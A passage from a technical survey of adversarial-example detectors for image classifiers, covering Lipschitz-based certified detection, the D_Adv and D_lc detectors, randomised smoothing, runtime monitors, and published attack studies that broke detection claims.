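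A perturbation of size ε can therefore lower an outlier's score by at most ε. Suppose the detector rejects scores above 0.3, and an image of a billboard scores 0.8. A perturbation of size 0.14 can lower the score to no less than 0.66, so the detector still rejects the image. The same guarantee covers every outlier that scores more than 0.44.

It also yields a certified version of the AUROC, a standard measure of detectors. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen outlier scores higher than a randomly chosen normal input. Subtracting ε from every outlier's score and recomputing the AUROC gives a value that no attack on the outliers can push it below. If three outliers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and three normal inputs score 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, the outlier scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. With ε = 0.25, the outliers' scores fall to 0.65, 0.35 and 0.05, the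 outlier scores higher in only five pairs, and the AUROC drops to 0.56. Béthune and colleagues introduced a certified AUROC that takes no more computation than the ordinary one. They report that their method was competitive with others on tabular and image data and much more robust to attacks.

The same inequality makes the score nearly useless against a small perturbation of a normal image. If a clean stop sign scores −0.5, every altered version within 0.14 scores at most −0.36, so the detector accepts it even if the classifier labels it "give way". To catch it, the engineer would have to set the threshold below −0.36, but the detector would then also reject every clean sign that scores above the threshold. A Lipschitz anomaly score stops an attacker from disguising a foreign object as a sign, but detecting a slightly altered sign still requires the classifier's margin.

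### Nearest neighbours in a Lipschitz feature space

Distances to stored examples can also replace the class scores. In *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) passed the training images through a network and stored the resulting features. They then gave each new image the label of the stored examples with the closest features.

If the network has a certified Lipschitz bound L and the system uses only the single nearest neighbour, the triangle inequality gives a certified radius. Let d₁ be the distance from the image's features to the nearest stored example of the predicted class, and d₂ the distance to the nearest one of any other class. A perturbation of size ε moves the features by at most Lε, so it can increase d₁ and decrease d₂ by at most Lε each. The label therefore can't change if ε is below the certified radius (d₂ − d₁) / (2L),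 where d₂ − d₁ serves as the margin. The distance to the nearest example of any class could be used as an anomaly score, which the attacker can change by at most Lε.

On MNIST, the average certified radius was 0.86. For 80% of the test images, Sitawarin and Wagner certified that no ℓ2 perturbation of up to 0.5 would change the network's label. For perturbations of up to 1, they certified 36%. These figures include images the network labels incorrectly, so a detector that rejects every uncertified image would have false positive rates of 20% and 64%. The GloRo network did better on the same data, with a certified accuracy of 62.8% at the larger budget of 1.58, so a detector built on it would reject at most 37.2% of clean images.

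Sitawarin and Wagner also tested versions that had no Lipschitz bound and took a vote among 75 neighbours. These looked far stronger, and their attack needed an average perturbation of 3.07 to fool the best of them. Such figures depend on the attack, however. Another version appeared very robust at first, but a different attack on the first hundred images succeeded with perturbations that averaged only about 2.0.

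## Experiments with detectors on pretrained classifiers

Engineers often can't retrain a network, and the available global bounds for an ordinary image classifier are too loose to use. Zhang and colleagues replace the global bound with an estimate that the detector computes for each input. They tested this on standard classifiers for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

### Two detectors that estimate the Lipschitz constant

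The two-margin inequality contains two numbers that a deployed detector doesn't have, the Lipschitz constant and the clean original's margin. The first detector, D_Adv, gets a substitute for both by attacking the input it receives:

1. Run the classifier on the input z and record the predicted class and its margin, q(z).
2. Search within an ℓ2 distance of ε for an input z′ on which that class does badly. The search takes up to 10 gradient steps and stops early if the label changes.
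3. Compute q(z′), the lead at z′ of the class predicted for z. If the label has changed, this number is negative.
4. Estimate the Lipschitz constant as L′ = (q(z) − q(z′)) / (√2 · max(‖z − z′‖, ε)).
5. Reject z if q(z) + q(z′) ≤ √2 · L′ · ε.

Step 5 is the two-margin inequality with z′ in place of the clean original and L′ in place of L.

The second detector, D_lc, also computes a "local centroid" z̃ by taking 10 steps from z in the direction that increases the margin. An adversarial input lies close to a class boundary, so it should be some distance from its centroid. If z is a successful adversarial version of x, the centroid has the same wrong label as z. The two-margin inequality for x and z̃, combined with the triangle inequality, then gives

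‖z̃ − z‖ ≥ (q(z̃) + q(x)) / (√2 · L) − ε.

D_lc replaces q(x) with q(z′) and L with (q(z̃) − q(z′)) / (√2 · max(‖z̃ − z′‖, ε)). It rejects z if the resulting inequality holds.

### The estimate cancels

The search for z′ never goes further than ε from z, so the maximum in step 4 is always ε. Putting L′ into step 5 gives

q(z) + q(z′) ≤ q(z) − q(z′),

which simplifies to q(z′) ≤ 0. D_Adv therefore rejects an input exactly when the defender's own attack changes its label, or at least produces a tie. The Lipschitz estimate has no effect on the decision.

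Suppose the classifier labels an image "give way" with a margin of 0.4, and the defender's attack pushes "give way" 0.2 behind another class. The left side of the test is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 and the right side is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, so the detector rejects the image. If the attack only cuts the lead to 0.1, the sides are 0.5 and 0.3, and the detector accepts it.

D_lc also rejects an input when the label changes, provided that the class still leads at the centroid. With q(z′) ≤ 0, the ratio of q(z̃) + q(z′) to q(z̃) − q(z′) is at most 1, so the right side of the D_lc test is at most max(‖z̃ − z′‖, ε) − ε. By the triangle inequality, ‖z̃ − z′‖ is at most ‖z̃ − z‖ + ε, so the right side is at most ‖z̃ − z‖ and D_lc rejects the input.

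D_lc can also reject inputs whose label the attack failed to change. Given the same z′, it should reject everything that D_Adv rejects and perhaps a little more. Most of the published rates fit this, but those for ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, do not. At ε = 0.5, D_lc rejected 32.8% of clean images and D_Adv rejected 34.4%, so the two detectors probably ran on different images or with different searches.

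D_Adv may still be a good detector. A successful adversarial input z lies within ε of its clean original, which has a different label. A perfect search around z would therefore always find an input with a different label, and the detector would catch every such attack without a Lipschitz constant. D_Adv replaces the exhaustive search in Tramèr's construction with 10 gradient steps, which can miss such an input.

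### What the certificate covers

Zhang and colleagues report a third figure beside the true and false positive rates, which they call cert%. This is the share of successful adversarial inputs that the detector rejects and for which the estimate L′ was large enough for their proof. For D_Adv, "large enough" means at least

L* = (q(x̂) + q(x)) / (√2 · ‖x̂ − x‖),

where x̂ is the adversarial input and x is its clean original. They prove that D_Adv rejects every adversarial input that meets this condition.

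The condition depends on x, which only the experimenter has. Suppose the attacker used the whole budget on the "give way" image. The estimate covers a sum of margins up to 0.6, and the adversarial margin is 0.4. The detector rejects this image regardless of the clean original's margin. If the original was a stop sign with a margin of 0.15, the sum is 0.55 and the rejection counts as certified. With an original margin of 0.3, the sum is 0.7 and the rejection doesn't count.

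Experimenters can compute cert% after the fact, on attacks they made themselves, but a deployed system can't compute it for the image in front of it. Cert% also doesn't cover accepted images, which are the ones a car acts on. Acceptance under L′ only means that a search failed, whereas acceptance under a valid global bound proves that the label would have been the same without any attack.

The paper distinguishes three levels of protection: full certification with a known global bound, conditional certification with L′, and purely empirical rejections. Its broader claims, such as that an adaptive attacker cannot bypass the certificate, hold only for full certification.

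Taking the largest of several estimates can raise cert%. For D_Adv on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.1, cert% rose from 76.4% to 93.5%, while the false positive rate rose by two percentage points. The larger estimate no longer cancels exactly, so the detector can reject some inputs whose label z′ didn't change.

### Detection rates and false alarms

The main experiments used BIM, an attack that repeats small gradient steps. FGSM, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack gave similar results on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In the table, TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates, and all figures are percentages. LeNet-5, VGG16 and ResNet-50 are convolutional networks, and ViT-B/16 is a transformer.

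| Classifier | ε (ℓ2) | D_Adv TPR | D_Adv FPR | D_Adv cert% | D_lc TPR | D_lc FPR | D_lc cert% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 0.5 | 100.0 | 8.0 | 94.0 | 100.0 | 8.5 | 86.0 |
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 2.0 | 100.0 | 47.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 | 47.5 | 75.0 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 0.05 | 100.0 | 15.3 | 63.2 | 100.0 | 15.6 | 62.4 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 0.1 | 100.0 | 29.5 | 76.4 | 100.0 | 29.9 | 75.0 |
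| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 0.3 | 100.0 | 74.8 | 83.4 | 100.0 | 75.8 | 80.4 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 0.5 | 100.0 | 92.7 | 82.6 | 100.0 | 93.6 | 78.8 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.1 | 99.5 | 9.0 | 20.4 | 99.7 | 9.4 | 63.8 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 1.0 | 99.8 | 54.8 | 41.9 | 99.8 | 53.5 | 76.3 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 0.1 | 97.4 | 2.8 | 35.1 | 100.0 | 3.6 | 63.0 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 1.0 | 98.0 | 25.0 | 58.8 | 99.3 | 26.6 | 77.5 |

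The CIFAR-10 true positive rates come from about 500 successful attacks at each budget. With no misses in 500, the real miss rate against that kind of attack could still be as high as 0.6%. (The appendix text also gives D_Adv a true positive rate of 69–96% on CIFAR-10, which contradicts the tables.)

D_Adv rejects any input whose label its attack can change, so its false positive rate measures how fragile the classifier is. At ε = 0.5, the defender's attack changed the label of 92.7% of the clean test images, producing a working adversarial example each time. The halved threshold, which has a weaker guarantee, allows the detector to search only within ε/2. This would lower the false positive rate at ε = 0.5 to the rate now found at 0.25, which lies between the 55.4% reported at 0.2 and the 74.8% reported at 0.3.

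Networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound can reject fewer clean images than these detectors at similar budgets. LipNeXt trained without extra data rejects at most 26.8% of clean CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 0.14, and its guarantee is proven. D_Adv on VGG16 rejects 29.5% at a smaller budget of 0.1. At a budget of about 0.42, LipNeXt rejects at most 56.7%, while D_Adv rejects 86.0% at 0.4.

The 3.6% false positive rate for ViT-B/16 is the most attractive figure in the table, but it is for a tiny ℓ2 budget of 0.1. An ImageNet image at the usual 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and this budget lets an attacker change about 650 of them by one 8-bit step (1/255) each. A budget of 1.0 allows the same change to 43% of the values, and the false positive rate rises to 26.6%.

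On this transformer, Zhang and colleagues compared their detectors with A²D, an earlier detector that measures the size of the perturbation needed to change the label. At ε = 0.1, A²D caught 89.5% of attacks and rejected 11.2% of clean images, and D_lc did better on both measures. At ε = 1.0, A²D caught 93.1% of attacks and rejected the same 11.2% of clean images, while D_lc caught 99.3% but rejected more than twice as many clean images. After the cancellation, A²D and D_Adv are closely related, since both test an input by attacking it.

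ContraNet trains a second network to reconstruct the image and checks whether the reconstruction fits the label. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.5, it caught 85.0% of attacks and rejected 9.0% of clean images. D_Adv caught all of the attacks but also rejected nearly all clean images.

False alarms are more common in the ℓ∞ norm. At 2/255, D_lc rejected 90.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images, and even a brightness shift of 8/255 is barely visible.

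### An attack that aims for a large margin

An attacker who knows the detector can look for a wrong label with the largest possible margin. Zhang and colleagues ran this attack with 100 optimisation steps per image. In the table, "label changed" is the share of images on which the attack fooled the classifier, and "evaded" is the share on which it also got past the detector.

| Data set | ε | Label changed | D_Adv TPR | D_Adv evaded | D_lc TPR | D_lc evaded |
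|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 26.1% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet | 0.1 | 14.1% | 87.4% | 1.8% | 99.0% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet | 0.3 | 33.6% | 91.6% | 2.8% | 97.2% | 0.9% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 70.3% | 98.8% | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.3% |

Evasion rates on ImageNet are low partly because the attack seldom fooled the classifier. At ε = 0.1, about one in eight of the attacks that fooled the classifier also evaded D_Adv.

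The certificate did much worse than the detectors. For D_Adv on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.1, cert% fell from 76.4% under BIM to 9.0%, because a larger adversarial margin raises L*. Using several estimates raised it to 98.0%.

This attack is sensible against a detector that compares the margin with a threshold, but D_Adv doesn't do that, since q(z) cancels. To evade D_Adv, an attacker needs a wrongly labelled input from which the defender's 10 steps fail to reach another label, and the paper includes no attack with that goal. The defender's search also seems weak. On ImageNet at ε = 1.0, the attacker changed the label of 70.3% of images, while the search flipped only 54.8% of clean ones on ResNet-50. The search is also coarse, because each step changes every pixel value by ε/10. For a CIFAR-10 image, that gives each step an ℓ2 length of about 5.5ε, so the algorithm has to shrink the result back to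 the edge of the permitted ball every time.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, greatly reduces false positives. Retraining VGG16 on ℓ2 attacks of size 0.5 lowered D_Adv's false positive rate at ε = 0.5 from 92.7% to 29.8%, and D_lc's from 93.6% to 32.2%. At ε = 0.1, the rates after retraining were 7.0% and 7.6%.

D_Adv also started to miss attacks. Its true positive rate was 92.0% at ε = 0.05 and 98.4% at ε = 0.5, while D_lc's stayed at 99% or above. The retrained network resists both the attacker's and the defender's attacks, so the defender's 10 steps don't always recover the clean label.

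For an engineer who can retrain, these false positive rates are lower than that of LipNeXt trained without extra data, which is at least 41.7% at a budget of 0.42, but they come without LipNeXt's proof. Adversarial training also usually reduces clean accuracy somewhat, and the paper doesn't report the reduction here.

### Running time

The detectors make several passes through the network for each image. Zhang and colleagues timed them on one NVIDIA V100 graphics processor. The "stronger" detectors are the versions that use several estimates.

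| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| D_Adv | 20 ms | 71 ms | 190 ms |
| D_Adv, stronger | 48 ms | 183 ms | 451 ms |
| D_lc | 63 ms | 151 ms | 421 ms |
| D_lc, stronger | 155 ms | 341 ms | 765 ms |
| Randomised smoothing | 335 ms | 437 ms | 3,757 ms |

According to the paper, a detector in a self-driving car needs to run in tens of milliseconds, and a camera recording 30 frames a second leaves 33 milliseconds per frame. Only D_Adv on MNIST runs within that time. A faster processor would narrow the gap, but D_lc on ImageNet would have to run almost 13 times as fast to do the same.

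### The certified test on SortNet

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) also tested a network with a known Lipschitz bound. In *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, they introduced SortNet, whose neurons sort their inputs before adding them up with fixed weights. They designed it for the ℓ∞ norm, in which ordinary Lipschitz networks do badly. They proved that, even for a function as simple as the logical OR of d inputs, no network of norm-limited linear layers and elementwise activations can certify a radius above 1/(2d) on every example, although a radius of 1/2 is possible.

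The known constant allows the fully certified test, which rejects an input if its margin is below √2 · L · ε. The comparison also included CRM, the ReLU network that Fazlyab and colleagues trained with their improved bound. Almost every detector caught every attack, and D_Adv never caught fewer than 99%, so the table gives only false positive rates on CIFAR-10.

| ε (ℓ2) | SortNet, certified-radius rule | CRM, certified-radius rule | SortNet, fully certified test | SortNet, D_Adv | SortNet, D_lc |
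|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22.0% | 25.2% | 10.5% | 9.3% | 10.1% |
| 0.3 | 59.0% | 68.0% | 31.5% | 21.3% | 25.8% |
| 0.5 | 86.0% | 96.0% | 58.5% | 35.3% | 40.7% |
| 1.0 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 95.0% | 59.0% | 63.5% |

The first and third percentage columns should be identical if the certified-radius rule and the certified test use the same network, norm, bound and images, because the two are then the same inequality. However, the published rates at ε = 0.3 are 59.0% and 31.5%.

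The choice of norm could explain part of the difference. SortNet's Lipschitz constant of 1 holds in the ℓ∞ norm, so an ℓ2 perturbation of size ε can move each score by at most ε and the gap between two scores by at most 2ε. SortNet's design therefore justifies a threshold of 2ε. A threshold of √2 · ε would require the whole vector of scores to have a constant of 1 in ℓ2. If the certified test used √2 with L = 1, its threshold was too low for a proof, and its 100% true positive rate was only an experimental result.

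That still would not account for the whole gap, because the ratio of 2 to √2 is only 1.41. The radius rule at ε = 0.3 rejects about as many images as the certified test at 0.5, so its threshold appears to be at least about 1.7 times the certified test's. At ε = 0.5 it rejects fewer than the certified test does at 1.0, so the factor is less than 2. The appendix proves the inequality but gives no constants or margins for the two rules. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the claim that the new test has far fewer false alarms than the certified-radius rule has no support.

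At ε = 0.5, the fully certified detector rejected 58.5% of clean images. The paper's discussion section also misstates this false positive rate as 35–41%, which are the rates of D_Adv and D_lc.

### Randomised smoothing as a detector

Randomised smoothing derives a certified radius from the share of noisy copies of an image that the classifier assigns to the most common class, so it needs no Lipschitz bound. Zhang and colleagues turned it into a detector that rejects an image if this radius is below ε. They used 512 copies of each image and a noise level of 0.25.

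On VGG16 at ε = 0.1, this detector caught 53.0% of attacks and rejected 60.2% of clean images, so rejecting images at random would have done better. The radius applies to the vote among noisy copies of the image rather than to the classifier itself, so an attack can change the classifier's label while the copies still agree on the old one. The detector then accepts the image even though the system outputs the wrong label.

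A "conservative" version also checks whether the classifier and the vote agree. According to the paper, this version rejects an image only if the two disagree and the radius is too small, so it could never reject more images than the original. But it rejected 93.8% of clean images at ε = 0.1, so the actual rule must have been different.

The settings also put the method at a disadvantage. VGG16 was not trained on noisy images. With such training, the false positive rate at ε = 0.1 dropped to 21.4%, but the detector then caught only 47.6% of attacks. In addition, 512 votes are too few to certify a large radius. Even if all of them agree, the certified radius is about 0.55 at this noise level with the usual 99.9% confidence, so the detector has to reject every image at larger budgets, as it did on ImageNet from ε = 0.6 upwards.

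### Monitors that limit false alarms

Some detectors come with a guarantee about clean inputs rather than about attacks. *The Taboo Trap* (2018) trains a network to keep its internal activations within chosen limits on normal data and raises an alarm when an input pushes them outside those limits. It reports almost no computational overhead at run time and suggests choosing the limits at random for each deployment and keeping them secret, like a cryptographic key.

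Shumailov and colleagues extended this in 2020 to the Certifiable Taboo Trap (CTT). According to Zhang and colleagues, CTT certifies that it does not flag clean inputs, but it may miss attacks. In their comparison it still flagged 3.0% or 6.4% of clean CIFAR-10 images, depending on the threshold setting, so the guarantee can't extend to every new clean image. At a budget of 0.02, the setting with 3.0% false alarms caught 96.5% of single-step FGSM attacks but only 49.9% of PGD attacks. D_lc caught every attack of both types and rejected 6.0% of clean images.

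Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, uses the ranges of values that neurons near the network's output take. An earlier monitor, from *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018), stores which neurons are on and off for correctly classified training images and accepts a new image if its pattern is close enough to a stored one. On a laboratory race track, Cheng found that monitors of this general kind raised too many false alarms, for instance after slight changes in the light.

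Cheng's version prepares for such changes in advance:

1. For each training image, compute a lower and an upper limit for every monitored neuron, valid for all versions of the image in which no input value changes by more than Δ.
2. For each neuron, store the lowest lower limit and the highest upper limit over all training images.
3. In operation, raise a warning if any neuron leaves its stored range.

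The monitor therefore never raises a warning for an input within Δ of a training image. On the race track, where a network planned the vehicle's path from camera images, the false positive rate fell from 0.62% to 0.125%. At 30 frames a second, that is one false warning every 27 seconds instead of one every 5. The monitor detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before.

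However, this guarantee helps an attacker who uses small perturbations. If the attacker changes each value in a training image by at most Δ, the monitor is certain to give no warning, even if the network's output is now badly wrong. Cheng built the monitor to recognise unfamiliar scenes and did not test it on attacks. It uses the computed limits to widen the range of inputs it accepts, although the same limits could be used to expose a fragile prediction.

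### Rejecting inputs by their verified radius

*Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a detector that rejects inputs with a small certified radius, as a Lipschitz-based detector does, but gets the radius from a verifier called ERAN. ERAN tracks the possible values of every neuron and checks whether the label can change within a given ℓ∞ distance. In its fast mode, it can underestimate the radius but not overestimate it. Once the engineer has fixed a threshold, each input needs only one check.

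The experiment used a small convolutional network that labelled 98.62% of MNIST images correctly. The table shows the percentage of inputs rejected at several thresholds, out of 100 inputs of each kind. HopSkipJump is an attack that uses only the network's predicted labels.

| Threshold (ℓ∞) | Correctly labelled | Mislabelled clean | FGSM, 0.1 | FGSM, 0.05 | Carlini–Wagner | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
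| 0.006 | 0 | 49 | 62 | 87 | 89 | 100 |
| 0.010 | 3 | 75 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.014 | 13 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

At the threshold of 0.010, the detector rejected 3% of the images the network labelled correctly and three quarters of the network's ordinary mistakes. Counting those mistakes as clean inputs raises the false positive rate to about 4%.

A threshold of 0.010 guarantees the rejection of every successful attack of up to that size, by the argument for certified radii. The FGSM attacks in the table changed pixels by five or ten times as much, so the guarantee doesn't cover them, and their high rejection rates are experimental results. The Carlini–Wagner and HopSkipJump attacks search for the smallest perturbation that works. They stop just past the decision boundary, where the certified radius is tiny, so they are the easiest to detect. FGSM with the larger perturbation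 was the hardest to detect.

The method did poorly on CIFAR-10, where the network's accuracy was only 73.66%. In a sample of 10 inputs of each kind, correctly labelled images and FGSM images with a perturbation of 0.1 both had an average radius of 0.0017. The radii of the two groups were too similar for any threshold to separate them. Liu and colleagues attribute the poor result to the network's low accuracy.

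Each check took 0.23 seconds for the MNIST network and 1.7 seconds for the CIFAR-10 network, on a desktop processor without a graphics card. ERAN's exact mode took 11 seconds per check for a network of 100 neurons.

Liu and colleagues recognise that an attacker who knows the method could aim for adversarial inputs with a large radius. As a second defence, they propose checking whether the radii of recent inputs still follow a normal distribution, although the radii of valid inputs failed that test on 9 of their 34 networks. They expect such attacks to be very difficult on an accurate network, but they didn't try one.

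## Attack studies: tests of detection claims and inputs that detectors accept

Researchers have often broken detectors that performed well in their designers' own tests. In two studies, they attacked a total of 23 published defences, many of them detectors, and bypassed every one.

### Ten detectors and three kinds of attacker

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers against three kinds of attacker. The first was unaware of the detector and targeted only the classifier. The second knew the detector and all its parameters. The third knew how the defender had trained the detector but had no access to the trained detector itself.

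Six of the ten detectors did significantly worse than claimed even against the unaware attacker. Against the fully informed attacker, five added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data sets.

Some detectors performed very well until the attacker knew about them. Grosse and colleagues retrain the classifier with an extra class for adversarial images. A GloRo network also has an extra class for rejected inputs, but it computes that class's score from a Lipschitz bound instead of learning the class from examples of attacks. Gong and colleagues train a separate network to detect adversarial images. Feinman and colleagues run the classifier several times with dropout, which switches off neurons at random, and reject an image if the predictions vary too much. The table gives the results on MNIST, where fooling the unprotected classifier took an average ℓ2 perturbation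 of 2.05.

| Detector | Unaware attacks caught | Informed attacks that succeeded | Average perturbation of informed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class | 98.5% | 100% | 2.26 |
| Separate network | 98% | 100% | 2.31 |
| Dropout | 75% | 98% | 3.68 |

Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack on the dropout detector failed, with the detector still catching 60% of the images. They could have reported then that the detector offered real protection, but they worked out why the attack was failing, changed the quantity it optimised, and succeeded 98% of the time. The detector did make attacks harder. On CIFAR-10, it increased the necessary perturbation about fivefold, to 1.1, although people still couldn't see the change.

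Success on MNIST did not reliably predict success on other images. Another detector by Feinman and colleagues measures how closely an image's internal features resemble those of training images with the same label. On MNIST, attackers who knew about the detector needed an average perturbation of 3.81 to evade it. On CIFAR-10, the detector could not work because 80% of the adversarial images resembled the training images more closely than their clean originals did.

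Carlini and Wagner recommend that designers report the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%. Even for a tiny budget, D_Adv's false positive rate on the ImageNet transformer is 2.8%, well above that level.

### Attacks designed for the defence

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that an adversary constructs after the defence is completely specified. The adversary may use everything known about the defence and is limited only by the threat model, which states the assumptions about what attackers can do, including their budget.

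In 2017, almost no designers tested their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed for the specific defence being tested. By 2020 nearly all of them did, but the tests were often too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked 13 defences from leading machine-learning conferences, each under its own threat model, and bypassed all 13. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. But they tailored each attack to its target, and no single attack would have worked on every defence.

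One of the 13 was a detector by Roth and colleagues (2019) that adds random noise to an image and rejects it if the gaps between the class scores change too much. They reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that standard attacks are easy to spot for one of two reasons. Attacks that minimize the perturbation stop just past a class boundary, where a little noise changes the label. Attacks that use the whole budget tend to produce abnormally high confidence. An attacker who aims for ordinary-looking scores avoids both problems. The first attack of this kind cut the detection rate to 17%, or 10% for a version of the detector with ten sources of noise. A refined attack cut it to 0% and still fooled the classifier every time.

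A small certified Lipschitz bound prevents this attack because, under the two-margin inequality, a successful adversarial input within the perturbation budget cannot imitate a clean image with a large margin. An ordinary network's bound is too loose to prevent the attack.

Tramèr and colleagues also found that many designers had tested their defences with attacks that optimised the wrong quantity, so even a perfect optimiser might fail to evade the defence. The large-margin attack on D_Adv has the same problem.

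### Checking a claim without an attack

Tramèr's theorem lets researchers check a detector's reported figures without attacking it. Tramèr surveyed 14 detectors tested on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each, he calculated the share of images on which it was supposedly robust at its budget ε, and compared this with the share for the best known classifier at ε/2. For 12 of the 14, the reported figures implied a classifier more robust than any then known.

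For example, Miller and colleagues (2019) reported figures for a CIFAR-10 detector that imply it is robust on at least 75% of images at an ℓ2 budget of 2.9. By the theorem, there would then be a classifier, possibly a very slow one, that is robust on at least 75% of images at a budget of 1.45. The best classifier Tramèr knew of was robust on 30%. Either Miller and colleagues' result implied more than double the best known robust accuracy, or stronger attacks would have lowered their figure. Most of the surveyed designers had tested only fixed attacks, which supports the second explanation.

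Another detection claim can't be right, regardless of progress in classification. Raghuram and colleagues (2021) tested a detector on MNIST with an ℓ2 budget of 8.9, which is much larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another class. An attacker could therefore replace a typical "3" with a genuine "5" and stay within the budget, and no detector could tell that image from a clean one.

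The check can only cast doubt on a claim. The detector by Roth and colleagues passed it because its implied robust accuracy at 8/255 was 66%, below the best classifier's 79% at 4/255. But the adaptive attack had already reduced the detector's detection rate to zero.

D_Adv also passes the test. On the adversarially trained VGG16, it rejects 29.8% of clean images at ε = 0.5, so it is robust on at most 70.2% of them. LipNeXt, with extra training data, certifies 68.6% at a distance of 0.28, which is more than half of ε. D_Adv's high false positive rate makes its high detection rate more believable, because the two rates together do not imply a breakthrough.

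The two certified results mentioned earlier almost match, with 37% for the detector at 8/255 and 39% for the classifier at 4/255. For detectors tested only with attacks, the implied robustness was up to 74 percentage points higher than that of the best classifier. Weak attacks can inflate measured detection rates but not certified results, so the certified results are better evidence of how much a reject option helps. They also agree with the theorem's factor of two.

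### Strong certificates for wrong labels

A certified detector catches every label-changing perturbation up to size ε, but an attacker may use a larger one. Suppose the detector with the full threshold accepts an adversarial input x̂ whose clean original x has a certified radius of r. The network gives one label to every input within r of x and a different label to every input within ε of x̂. These two regions can't overlap, so x̂ must be more than r + ε away from x.

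That distance can be small compared with changes that people overlook. For a budget of 36/255 and a clean radius of 0.2, the distance is 0.34, about a fifth of the ℓ2 norm of the barely visible brightness shift.

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, searched for large-norm perturbations that look natural, produce a wrong label and receive a strong certificate. They penalised abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels and changes in colour balance, so the result often looks like soft shading. They first tested classifiers protected by randomised smoothing. The table compares the average certified radii of clean and attacked images.

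| Data set | Noise level | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the attacked images had larger certified radii than the clean ones at every noise level. A detector that rejected images with a small radius would probably reject more clean images than attacked ones. On ImageNet, the attacked images had a larger average radius only at the lowest noise level, and only slightly. The ImageNet attack was also more limited. Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten wrong classes because trying all of them would have taken too long.

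They then attacked CROWN-IBP, a method that certifies networks by computing a range of possible values for every neuron. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the larger CIFAR-10 networks gave a correct label and a certificate to 29% of clean images on average. They gave a wrong label and a certificate to 33% of attacked images. At 2/255 the figures were 46% and 50%. (The text of the paper puts the second of these at roughly 15%, which contradicts its own table.)

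The CROWN-IBP certificates in Ghiasi and colleagues' study were all mathematically correct, even though the labels were wrong. A Lipschitz certificate has the same limitation, because it too covers only a ball around the input it receives. The study didn't test Lipschitz-bounded networks, so it doesn't show how easily the attack would work on them.

Certificates can also help an attacker, because no perturbation smaller than the certified radius can change the label. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) describes an attack that uses certificates to look for the smallest perturbation that does. The attack found such perturbations 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduced their median size by more than 10%. A detector that rejects inputs with small margins would catch the smallest successful perturbation, so the attack is more dangerous to a system that computes certificates but never rejects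 an input.

### Changes that norms describe badly

Many harmless changes have a large norm. If the left half of a 32 by 32 pixel image is black and the right half is white, moving the edge one pixel to the right turns a column of 32 pixels from white to black in all three colours. The ℓ2 norm of this change is √96, or about 9.8, which is about 70 times the budget of 36/255. The car's camera could produce the same effect by moving slightly. Dimming a uniform grey image of the same size from 0.5 to 0.4 has a norm of 5.5. A small rotation can also have a large norm because it moves many edges at once.

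A patch, such as a sticker on a sign, changes a few pixels by a large amount. People can see the sticker but may not think it matters. Even the modest sticker described earlier had an ℓ2 norm of 4.3. An ℓ2 guarantee that covered it would also have to cover every other change of that size, including changes spread over the whole image.

A perturbation can change the object in an image and still have a fairly small norm. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph replaced with a pineapple by a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 19. Random noise with the same norm was imperceptible. A classifier that keeps its label for every perturbation of that size will give the pineapple image the same label as the original. If the label changes for some of these perturbations, the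 norm alone can't ensure that they are the ones that change the object.

Small objects make the conflict worse. Suppose a distant stop sign covers nine pixels of a 32 by 32 camera image, and each of its 27 colour values differs from the background by 0.3. Erasing the sign takes an ℓ2 perturbation of √(27 × 0.09), or about 1.56, which is less than the 1.74 for the brightness shift. A budget large enough to allow the harmless shift therefore also allows erasing the sign.

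### Small changes that alter the true label

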